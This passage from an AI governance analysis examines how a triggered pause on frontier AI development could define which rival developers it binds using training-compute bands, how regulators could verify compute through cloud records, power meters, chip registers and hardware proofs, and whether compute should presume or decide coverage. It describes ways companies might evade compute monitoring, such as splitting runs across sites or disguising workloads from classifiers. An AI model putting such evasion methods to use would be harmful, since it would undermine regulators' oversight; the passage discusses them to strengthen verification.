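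When work at different precisions shares the same chips, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak throughput for the lowest precision, because a regulator concerned about risk would rather overestimate compute than underestimate it. In a relative band, overestimating is cautious only when applied to rivals' compute. Overestimating the triggering model's compute raises the threshold, so some rivals that the pause should bind would be exempt.

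Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method overall because it is simple, works for any training technique and reveals less about the model. But it counts everything the chips did, and utilisation logs do not distinguish training from an evaluation running on the same chip. A regulator that wanted an itemised ledger would need details of the architecture, or would have to require developers to use separate chips for each item. The logs also miss compute that a developer buys through another company's model service. Because some part of a 100,000-chip cluster fails about every half hour, Erben and colleagues would let developers submit averages instead of a log for every chip.

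A pause law would have to set its own tolerance for mismatches between the two estimates. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. With k = 10, an error that large is as wide as the whole band, so an auditor should start asking questions once the gap exceeds twofold, since a gap up to that size can arise innocently.

### How errors add up in a relative band

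Under a fixed cutoff, only the error in a developer's own figure can change whether the pause binds it. A relative band compares two figures, and both may be wrong. Suppose a rival reports exactly one third of the triggering model's compute, and each true figure may differ from the reported one by 30%. The highest and lowest possible ratios are:

(1 ÷ 3) × (1.3 ÷ 0.7) ≈ 0.62

(1 ÷ 3) × (0.7 ÷ 1.3) ≈ 0.18

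With k = 3, the rival's compute as reported in the filings is exactly at the edge of the band, but its true compute could be well inside or well outside it. The same factor of 1.86 applies at any width, so a regulator that sets k at 10 might in effect be applying a width of anywhere from about 5 to 19, and one that sets k at 30 might be applying a width of anywhere from about 16 to 56.

These are worst cases, in which both figures are off by the full margin, in opposite directions. If the errors are independent and 30% represents about two standard deviations, the true ratio would lie between roughly 0.22 and 0.51 about 95% of the time. Errors that both companies share cancel out, so the ratio is still right if both leave out the same minor operations or both understate their figures by 20%. With a fixed cutoff, shared errors don't cancel out, and general underreporting would exempt every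 developer just above the cutoff.

A mistake within the 30% margin can change whether the pause binds a rival only if the rival's reported compute is within a factor of 1.86 of the line. In the earlier example with six developers, at most one rival falls in that range, whether A, B or D triggers the pause and whether k is 3 or 10.

An error in the triggering model's compute figure matters more than an error in another model's, because it changes the compute threshold for every developer. An auditor with limited time should therefore check the triggering model first. But nobody knows in advance which model that will be, so the regulator would have to check the largest models of all the leading developers before any of them reports a danger.

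The law could also narrow the margin of error. A developer knows much more about its compute after a run than before it, so the regulator could accept a 30% error in the first filing and only 10% in the final one. If both figures in the ratio could be off by up to 10%, a reported ratio of one third would mean a true ratio between 0.27 and 0.41.

### Evidence from outside the developer's books

A dishonest developer would falsify its chip counts, running times and utilisation, but a regulator could get these figures from other sources. Ansari rates how ready 20 hardware-related mechanisms are, from those regulators could deploy now to those still speculative. The table lists the ones most useful for checking a compute figure.

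| Evidence | What it can establish | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers' records | How many chips a customer rented and for how long | Deployable now |
| Power monitoring | That a site is running a very large computing load | Deployable now, for coarse detection |
| Chip register | How many advanced chips a company holds | Near-term |
| On-site inspection | Whether the declared chips and records exist | Deployable now |
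| Metering on the chip | How many operations each chip performed | Requires research and development |
| Cryptographic proof of training | That the declared run produced the declared model | Requires research and development |

#### Cloud providers' records

Cloud companies already record which chips a customer uses, for how long, how the network connects them and how much power they draw, because they need this information for billing and maintenance. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, so these records should cover most of their work. Google runs its own cloud, so other companies' records would cover little of its work, and any records Google supplied would not be independent.

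The records give only an upper limit on training compute. A million chips rented for 90 days can perform about 3.1 × 10^27 operations at 40% utilisation. The laboratory renting them might have used a tenth of that, or a third, for its largest model and the rest for experiments and customers. The upper limit could therefore easily be ten times the figure the regulator wants to check.

More detailed records narrow this down. A customer that holds tens of thousands of chips on a fast shared network for months is probably doing a large training run. Software classifiers can also recognise training from patterns of power use, network traffic and chip activity. Ansari reports that they identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. At that rate, they would misclassify about 50 jobs in 1,000, and nobody has systematically tested them against customers who try to disguise their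 work.

Access is mainly a legal problem. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, according to figures that Erben and colleagues cite, so the Commission would often need another government's help. They suggest starting with a voluntary scheme, in which a developer asks its cloud provider for records that support its own figures. A company just below the compute threshold would have good reason to request them.

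Ansari describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim in which cloud companies would add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning when the total reached set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data. A relative band has no threshold until a model triggers the pause, so the cloud companies would instead have to send the regulator a running total of each large customer's chip-hours.

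#### Power and chip inventories

Large training runs are hard to hide because their electricity use shows up in meter readings. The open model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training. If each chip in the 100,000-chip example draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for servers and cooling, the cluster uses about 3.4 million kilowatt-hours a day, over 900 times as much. Infrared images can also reveal the heat from an undeclared data centre.

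Power readings show that a company has a cluster of roughly the declared size and that the chips were busy, but not whether they were training a model, answering customers' questions or simulating the climate. Ansari found no published study of how often people monitoring power would mistake other work for AI training, and thinks regulators need those error rates before they rely on the method.

A chip register would record each advanced chip from the factory to its current owner. The small number of factories would make this easier, since fewer than two dozen plants worldwide made logic chips below the 14-nanometre generation in 2023. Erben and colleagues suggest that chip vendors could also disclose large sales. For a scope test based on capacity, the register would supply most of what the regulator needs, but it would also have to show who was renting the chips. For a test based on a model's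 training compute, it would only give an upper limit on the number of chips the developer could have used.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes making an inventory more useful by accounting for all large-scale use of compute. The laboratory with a million chips would have to explain all 3.1 × 10^27 operations, including those used for experiments and for serving customers. If the declared activities added up to only half the available chip-time, the regulator would know how large a hidden run might be. The developer would have to keep records of far more than its training runs. Those records would also help the regulator check, during a pause, that the chips had moved to permitted work.

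#### People inside the company

Amodei wants to embed evaluators in AI companies, mainly to assess risks. An evaluator with access to the job scheduler, the software that assigns work to chips, could also check training compute. The scheduler's records would show when a training run started and stopped and how many chips it used. With the training logs as well, the evaluator could confirm the numerical precision and separate the compute used for pretraining from that used for reinforcement learning and synthetic data, a breakdown that cloud bills and power meters can't provide.

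A regulator could check a company's training compute figures with existing technology, provided evaluators had the right access. A company could let an evaluator test its models but withhold the cluster's records, or it could train a model at another site that the evaluator never visited. A pause law should therefore give evaluators an explicit right to inspect compute records at every site the company uses.

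Inspectors could visit data centres to confirm that the chips are at their recorded locations. Ansari rates ordinary inspections as ready now, but they take a lot of labour and show only what is there on the day. The most demanding form of audit combines short-notice visits with continuous monitoring designed to detect deception. The researchers who proposed it say it is not yet feasible.

Employees may be the best safeguard against outright fraud, because a company that reported half its true compute would have to falsify records that many engineers use every day. The AI Act applies the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report violations, and California has a reporting channel for employees of frontier developers. These measures would help less if a company chose a low but defensible estimate within the 30% margin, because it wouldn't have to falsify anything.

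#### Hardware and cryptographic proofs

In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check training runs without relying on the developer's word. Ansari describes the proposal, as do Erben and colleagues. Firmware on each AI chip would periodically save a snapshot of the model's weights and calculate its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. The chip would store the hash or send it to a server the inspectors trust. The developer would keep a transcript of how it trained the model. Inspectors would collect logs from a sample of chips and check whether the snapshots matched the transcript.

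The scheme builds on proof of learning, in which a developer saves intermediate versions of a model and records the data it used between them. A verifier repeats a few short segments of the training, rather than the whole run, and checks that each leads from one saved version to the next.

Sampling makes the inspection manageable. Suppose 1% of a company's chips worked on an undeclared run. If inspectors chose 300 chips at random, the probability of finding at least one of them would be:

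1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

The scheme assumes the company could not alter the logs or keep some chips off the inspectors' list, so it also depends on a reliable chip register. Zero-knowledge proofs could show that a claim about the training was true without revealing anything else, but they take too much computation at this scale. Shavit instead suggested that the developer and the inspector run their checks on a neutral cluster that both trust. The detailed protocols for comparing logs with transcripts are still unfinished.

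Later designs would count operations in the hardware. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that record floating-point operations, but Nvidia built them for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against a company that wants to cheat. A stronger design, called FlexHEG, puts a second processor in a tamper-proof case with the AI chip to monitor all instructions and data that pass in or out. Its designers are confident that some version would work, though they expect strong physical security to take several years.

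Ansari cites an estimate that metering on chips would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become widespread. If work started today, metering would become widespread between 2032 and the end of 2034, so a pause law passed next year could not rely on it.

A domestic pause may not need cryptographic proof. Ansari expects companies that evade rules to use mostly logical tricks, such as altering firmware or restructuring their work to fool a classifier, rather than opening up chips in a laboratory. For a small number of well-known companies, cloud records, inspections and heavy penalties for false filings could together be enough. Cryptographic proof would be much more useful between governments that distrust each other, because they could not send investigators into each other's companies or prosecute those companies' managers.

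### Several sites and developers abroad

When a run uses different numbers of chips at different times, the Commission tells providers to apply the hardware formula to each period and add the results. An auditor can do the same for a run spread over several sites, but finding every site is difficult. If 40,000 of the 100,000 chips in the example were in a country that shared no records, the regulator could independently confirm only 1.9 × 10^26 of the 3.1 × 10^26 operations. That gap is larger than the 30% margin, and missing sites always make the developer's compute total too low.

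A company could also split a run on purpose, as criminals split bank deposits to avoid reporting rules. Ansari cites an analysis by the research organisation RAND, according to which BLOOM's 5.8 × 10^23 operations could in theory be hidden as 58 jobs of 10^22. A developer would have to split the example run into at least 32 pieces to keep each below 10^25, and each piece would need about 3,100 chips running for 90 days. A cloud company that saw only one piece might notice nothing unusual.

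The pieces would still have to exchange updates, which has traditionally required a very fast network, but newer methods need much less communication. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, and the sites training one of these, INTELLECT-1, synchronised only every 38 minutes. These models are small. Training 10 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^22 operations, about one five-thousandth of the example run, and Ansari's sources consider it unclear whether the methods can keep up with frontier training runs.

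Hiding a frontier-sized run therefore looks hard for now, but hiding one near the lower edge of a wide band would be much easier. If the example model triggered a pause and k were 30, the lower edge would be about 10^25 operations, which around 3,300 chips could reach in 90 days. A wide band allows for differences in efficiency, but it requires the regulator to check smaller developers, whose runs leave much less evidence.

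Regulators can require foreign developers to report figures that they have limited ability to check. The AI Act applies to any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever it is based, and foreign providers must appoint a representative in the EU. The laws in California, New York and Illinois apply to any developer whose models are accessible there, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. But a regulator in Brussels or Sacramento cannot simply send inspectors to a data centre in another country. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* divides the problem into locating the chips and then verifying that nobody is using the known chips for a large training run. Both tasks would be far easier with the host government's cooperation.

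If a foreign developer's model triggered the pause, the regulator might have to calculate the threshold from a training-compute figure it could not check. A law could avoid this by accepting a foreign model as the trigger only when the developer or its government had supplied verifiable compute records. Without those records, the domestic industry would not have to pause, even though the foreign finding might well be true.

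### Filing before the trigger

A regulator would need to determine within days which developers a pause binds, but requesting cloud records, visiting sites and arguing over numerical precision could each take weeks. Even the EU's two-week limit for a notification is too long. Developers must therefore have filed their figures, and the regulator must have checked the important ones, by the time a threshold finding is made.

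The filing line must also be low enough to cover the whole band. If the triggering model used 10^27 operations and k were 30, the band would start at about 3.3 × 10^25, so the EU's line of 10^25 would be sufficient. If the triggering model used 10^26 operations, the band would start at about 3.3 × 10^24, and the Commission might have no figures for the smaller developers inside it. A filing line at 10^24 would cover both cases. American legislators would need to set theirs well below their present cutoff, since Crowell & Moring count only a handful of models above 10^26 today.

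Figures for a run in progress soon go out of date. The example run adds about 3.5 × 10^24 operations a day, so a month-old total would be about 10^26 operations too low. According to Erben and colleagues, a developer that has committed its chips already knows the size of the cluster for each stage, the precision, the expected utilisation, the timetable, and the shortest and longest likely duration. If it filed those details, the regulator could calculate the total for any date, and the developer would need to file again only when its plans changed or the run ended.

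Cloud companies could report each large customer's chip-hours every month, and embedded evaluators could check the scheduler's records monthly too. On the day of a finding, the regulator would calculate the threshold and send orders to the developers clearly above it. It could then use the next few days to examine the one or two companies whose figures were too close to the threshold to judge immediately.

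## Whether the compute figure should decide or only presume

A developer that receives a pause order may reply that its model cannot do what the triggering model did. Lawmakers have to decide in advance whether that reply matters, and whether the developer may keep working while the regulator considers it.

### Three roles for the number

A compute line can work as a filter, a rebuttable presumption or a conclusive test. The table shows what each would mean for a developer above the line.

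| Role | On the day of the finding | Who has to prove something | What ends the developer's pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | The developer keeps working while evaluators test its models | The regulator | There is no pause unless the tests show the capability |
| Rebuttable presumption | The developer stops | The developer | Proof that it lacks the capability, or the end of the general pause |
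| Conclusive test | The developer stops | Nobody | Only the end of the general pause |

A milder presumption would let the developer keep working until the regulator had decided its case. This is close to a filter, except that a developer whose tests are inconclusive has to stop under the presumption but can continue under the filter. Capability tests are often inconclusive, so this difference could change the outcome of many cases.

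### The argument for a filter

Heim and Koessler start from the principle that the cruder a measure is, the less burdensome and less final the duties attached to it should be. Compute is crude but easy to measure, so it is useful for setting aside the many models that are very unlikely to cause large-scale harm. Capability tests on the remaining models should then determine which safeguards they need. Other fields work this way too. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins an ecological assessment by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and studies the risk more thoroughly only if it does.

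Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, apply the same reasoning to whether a company may start a large training run or release a model. They argue that compute should not determine when a risky activity may go ahead. In their view, a capability threshold can trigger a pause, but a compute threshold should lead only to scrutiny, oversight and some precautions, such as better security. Schuett does not oppose pauses, as he also co-wrote *Coordinated Pausing*.

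A triggered pause meets this standard for the triggering model, which has crossed a capability threshold. It does not meet the standard for rivals if compute alone determines which of them must pause, because they would then face one of the heaviest duties in AI law based only on a crude measure.

A bill that Anthropic drafted shows how much evidence one large developer thinks a halt should require. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, only a federal judge could suspend a model, at the Commerce Department's request. The danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and serious enough to cause over $1 billion in damage or leave more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it would revise the draft after safety advocates complained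 that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes it as an early draft and one of several competing proposals. Even a much looser version would require evidence about the model being suspended, whereas a conclusive compute test would bind rivals without any evidence about their models.

Heim and Koessler do allow exceptions. Precautionary measures can depend on compute if developers may drop them once they prove unnecessary. Compute may even decide the matter when the threshold is so high that it affects only a few well-resourced companies. Their example is a duty on large cloud providers to check who their customers are, which is far less burdensome than stopping work.

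They also advise setting higher thresholds for stricter duties. For a pause, this suggests a narrow band, but the differences in efficiency between developers suggested a wide one, with a k of about 30. A drafter who chooses the wide band to catch efficient rivals therefore has more reason to give the other developers in it a way to escape the pause.

### The case for binding at once

The argument for letting the compute figure bind developers immediately has four premises: capability tests take time, a rival that is not paused during testing keeps working, a short pause can be undone if it was mistaken, and compute, unlike capability, can be known beforehand. If all four are true, the regulator should pause every developer above the compute threshold on the first day and correct its mistakes afterwards.

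#### Capability tests take time

Heim and Koessler say that a thorough evaluation takes a lot of work. Even if the developer does not game the tests, it is hard to show that a model lacks a capability, because the testers may have failed to bring it out.

Some of this work could happen before a finding. Anthropic's framework would require developers to publish a risk report at least every six months, so a regulator would have recent results on file, though they might not be recent enough. At the rate of progress that Ho, Denain and colleagues measured, the frontier moves about 0.28 units in six months, more than the 0.2 units that separated the top ten models at the end of 2025.

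A regulator could also give the rivals' models only the test that the triggering model failed, which should be much quicker than a full evaluation. This would work best on finished models, since the result for a model halfway through training may change within a month. The premise therefore holds for a thorough evaluation, but a quick test could clear some weaker developers within days.

#### Delay lets rivals continue

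The 100,000-chip run from the earlier example would add about 10^26 operations in a month, a third of its total. A filter with a month-long review would let a rival do that much more training. The rival would also have a reason to hurry, because it would know that a pause might be coming. If it published its weights during the review, no later order could recall them.

A month makes little difference for a developer far behind the triggering model. The premise also supports a narrower order than a full pause. During the review, the regulator could forbid only the steps that are hardest to reverse, such as publishing weights or starting a large new training run, and let other work continue.

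#### A short pause can be undone

A training run can restart from a saved copy of the weights, so the pause itself destroys no technical work. Governments can also lift a halt quickly. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that US export controls forced Anthropic to suspend access to its most advanced models on 12 June 2026, that the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and that access returned the next day. This is encouraging evidence that officials can reverse an order, but it concerns access to finished models at one of the richest developers.

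Clearing a developer that was wrongly paused does not return the money it lost while waiting. At the $2 per chip-hour that Clark assumed in 2024, 100,000 idle chips cost $144 million in 30 days. MiniMax's research compute cost it about $12 million a month. A developer could use some of its chips for work that the pause permits, but it would still be paying salaries while customers and staff considered leaving. A start-up with three months of cash might fail before the regulator corrected the mistake. The legislature could compensate companies that the regulator later cleared, but this would help only if the money arrived in time.

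The pause may also not be short. In Alaga and Schuett's scheme, developers resume when they meet certain safety thresholds, and nobody can promise when that will be. A wrongful pause is short only if the developer can leave before the others do. The premise that a wrongful pause is short therefore supports a presumption that the developer can rebut quickly, but not a conclusive test.

#### Compute is known beforehand

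Heim and Koessler consider forecasts of capability highly unreliable, so compute has a clear advantage before training. But a company cannot foresee C*, so under a relative band only a regulator that has every company's filings and can calculate the line on the day gets the full advantage. Knowing the figures in advance lets the regulator issue the order quickly, but that doesn't make the order fair to a company that could not have planned for it.

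#### Weighing the two mistakes

A simple model shows how the costs of the two mistakes compare while the regulator reviews a case. Let p be the probability that a developer has the dangerous capability or will soon have it, W the cost of stopping it by mistake during the review, and X the expected harm if it is dangerous and stays free. Stopping it is the better choice if:

p × X > (1 − p) × W, or p > W ÷ (W + X)

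If a dangerous developer would have a 5% chance of causing $1 billion of damage during a month's review, X is $50 million. For a company the size of MiniMax, with W at $12 million, an immediate order makes sense if p is above 19%. For a company with 100,000 idle chips, W is $144 million and p would have to exceed 74%. But a larger company could run many more copies of a dangerous model, so its X would probably be higher. If X were $200 million, the threshold would fall to 42%.

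The 5% is invented and W counts only chips, so the exact results mean little. But the model does show that a regulator can reasonably stop a developer that is probably harmless if the potential damage is large enough. It also shows the problem with making the compute figure conclusive, which is that the regulator would have to keep that developer paused even if tests during the first month brought p close to zero and removed the case for stopping it.

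### How a provider rebuts the EU presumption

The EU already has a procedure for rebutting a presumption based on compute. Under *Article 52* of the EU AI Act, a provider whose model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP may argue in its notification that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. The European Commission rejects arguments that are not sufficiently substantiated.

The European Commission's (2025) guidelines put the burden of producing evidence on the provider. The provider's most direct argument is that its model does not match the most advanced models. It should submit benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model is unfinished. The Commission also strongly advises the provider to describe the model's architecture, size, data, training techniques and expected use of tools.

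The arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. In judging them, the Commission considers the model's achieved or expected scores and how far its compute exceeds the cutoff. It compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification, so the standard rises as the frontier advances. It does not accept the argument that the provider has made a dangerous model safe, because a model with safeguards still has risks that the provider must manage.

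The duties continue until the Commission tells the provider that it has accepted the arguments. The provider must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially, and the Commission can then reverse its decision. Before a rejection, the provider may read and respond to a draft, and it has access to its file except for other companies' business secrets.

The Commission can also designate a model because of its capabilities or impact instead of its compute. The provider must then wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment, and must give new reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

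### The same procedure during a pause

Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's decision on a provider's arguments. That is tolerable when the provider is writing risk assessments in the meantime, but during a pause its training would be stopped, and the pause might end before the Commission decided. The six-month wait after a designation would be worse, since a paused company could not ask to be released until it was over.

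Under the AI Act, a provider can argue before any incident that its model is well behind the frontier. After a threshold finding, the regulator would instead need to know whether the model has one particular capability. A model can be well behind overall and still be good at hacking, so a company's exemption from the general rule should not automatically exempt it from a pause.

The Commission relies heavily on what the provider submits, and a provider that wants to leave a pause has an incentive to submit low scores. Outside evaluators should therefore also run the decisive tests, with full access to the model and permission to train it further to bring out hidden abilities. The Commission's practice of considering how far a model exceeds the cutoff would work well in a pause too, with a developer just inside the band needing less evidence to get out than one with more compute than the triggering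 model.

Its rule that safeguards don't count would also apply to a pause. A developer with the capability belongs in the pause at first even if its security is excellent, though it can use that security to argue for resuming early. A developer that left the pause because its model was too weak would have to report further training, because a few more weeks of it could invalidate that finding.

The missing deadline could be modelled on an option in Anthropic's framework that would make the government agency go to court before imposing any remedy on a developer. If a catastrophic risk were imminent, the agency could act provisionally, but its order would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. In a triggered pause, the regulator could stop a developer on the first day based on the compute figure, and the order could lapse after 30 days unless the regulator had produced evidence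 about the developer's own models. The burden of proof would then shift from the developer to the regulator after the first month.

Developers could delay the tests until the order ran out, so the 30 days should start only when the developer gives evaluators the access they need. The regulator would also need enough evaluators to test several companies at once, and Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024 that neither regulators nor outside firms were ready for such work. If that is still true, many orders would lapse for lack of staff, including some against companies that have the capability.

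### Adding a money condition or a floor

A drafter could also combine the band with another condition to reduce mistakes before anyone needs to contest an order. Anthropic's framework combines compute with AI revenue above $500 million or research spending above $1 billion. Another possibility is to set a floor, so that the band's lower edge is the larger of 10^25 operations and C* ÷ k.

The six invented developers show how these rules differ. Suppose A and B earn and spend many billions of dollars a year. C spends $3 billion on research but sells nothing yet. D earns $200 million and spends $600 million. E earns $600 million from small, cheap models and spends $300 million, and F has almost no money. In the table, k = 10 and the triggering developer always stops.

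| Rule | Bound if A triggers | Bound if D triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Band alone | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D, E |
| Band, plus revenue above $500 million | A, B | A, B, D, E |
| Band, plus Anthropic's revenue-or-spending condition | A, B, C | A, B, C, D, E |
| Band with a floor of 10^25 | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D |
| Floor and Anthropic's condition together | A, B, C | A, B, C, D |

The revenue condition produces the worst error because it exempts C, which has 40% of A's compute. Adding research spending covers C again but still exempts D when A makes the finding. A pause most needs to cover rivals like D, which trains fairly large models on a modest budget. When D makes the finding, the money condition does not even exempt E, whose models are the smallest in the band. A company's finances would be more useful for deciding who gets the first hearing or compensation than for deciding who stops.

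The floor spares E when D triggers the pause, since a tenth of D's compute is only 4 × 10^24 operations. It has no effect when A triggers the pause. With k = 10, the floor matters only if the triggering model used less than 10^26 operations, and with k = 30 only if it used less than 3 × 10^26. Although the floor changes little, it lets every developer below 10^25 be certain that a rival's finding will not stop its work. It also helps the regulator, because the EU's existing notices would cover the whole band and nobody would have to file at 10^24.

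However, the floor exempts E only after a finding like D's, which is when E most deserves attention. DeepSeek-V3, trained with about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, would have been below the floor whatever the triggering model was. Like any fixed cutoff, the floor would also exempt increasingly capable models each year as methods improved.

A filter could cover the gap. Developers above the floor and inside the band would stop at once and could then contest the order. Those inside the band but below the floor, such as E, would keep working while evaluators gave their models the test that the triggering model had failed. The regulator would have to find these companies without the help of EU notices, perhaps through cloud providers' records. If it missed one, the result would be no worse than under the floor alone.

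### Letting capability decide

Anthropic's reason for considering a capability threshold later is that the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall. The case for one is stronger in a triggered pause. The pause is meant to stop developers that have a particular capability or are about to get it, and a capability test checks for that directly. A capability threshold would bind a company that had distilled the triggering model with little compute, but not one that had used a lot of compute to train a mediocre model. It would also fit the framework's requirement that an agency hold models of equivalent capability to the same standards. A compute threshold can treat two equally capable models differently because one developer used compute less efficiently.

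In a consultation on its draft guidelines, the EU's AI Office called benchmarks "too immature" to give reliable criteria for classifying models as general-purpose, according to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran. But a targeted test of hacking ability may well be more reliable than a test of whether a model is general-purpose.

The strongest argument for using compute would hold even if capability tests were excellent. A regulator cannot test every company in the world within days, so it must first choose whose models to test based on something it already knows, probably compute. Capability tests also cannot assess a model that does not exist yet. A company that has committed its chips to a training run ten times as large as the triggering model's has no model from that run to test, but it may be the rival that a pause most needs to stop.

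A pause law could copy the way the AI Act combines compute and capability. The Act's legal criterion is capability, and a model whose training compute exceeds a set figure is presumed to meet it. The Commission can specify benchmarks and other technical tools through delegated acts. If a pause law had the same structure, regulators could rely more on capability tests as the tests improved, and legislators would not have to rewrite the rule on who is covered.
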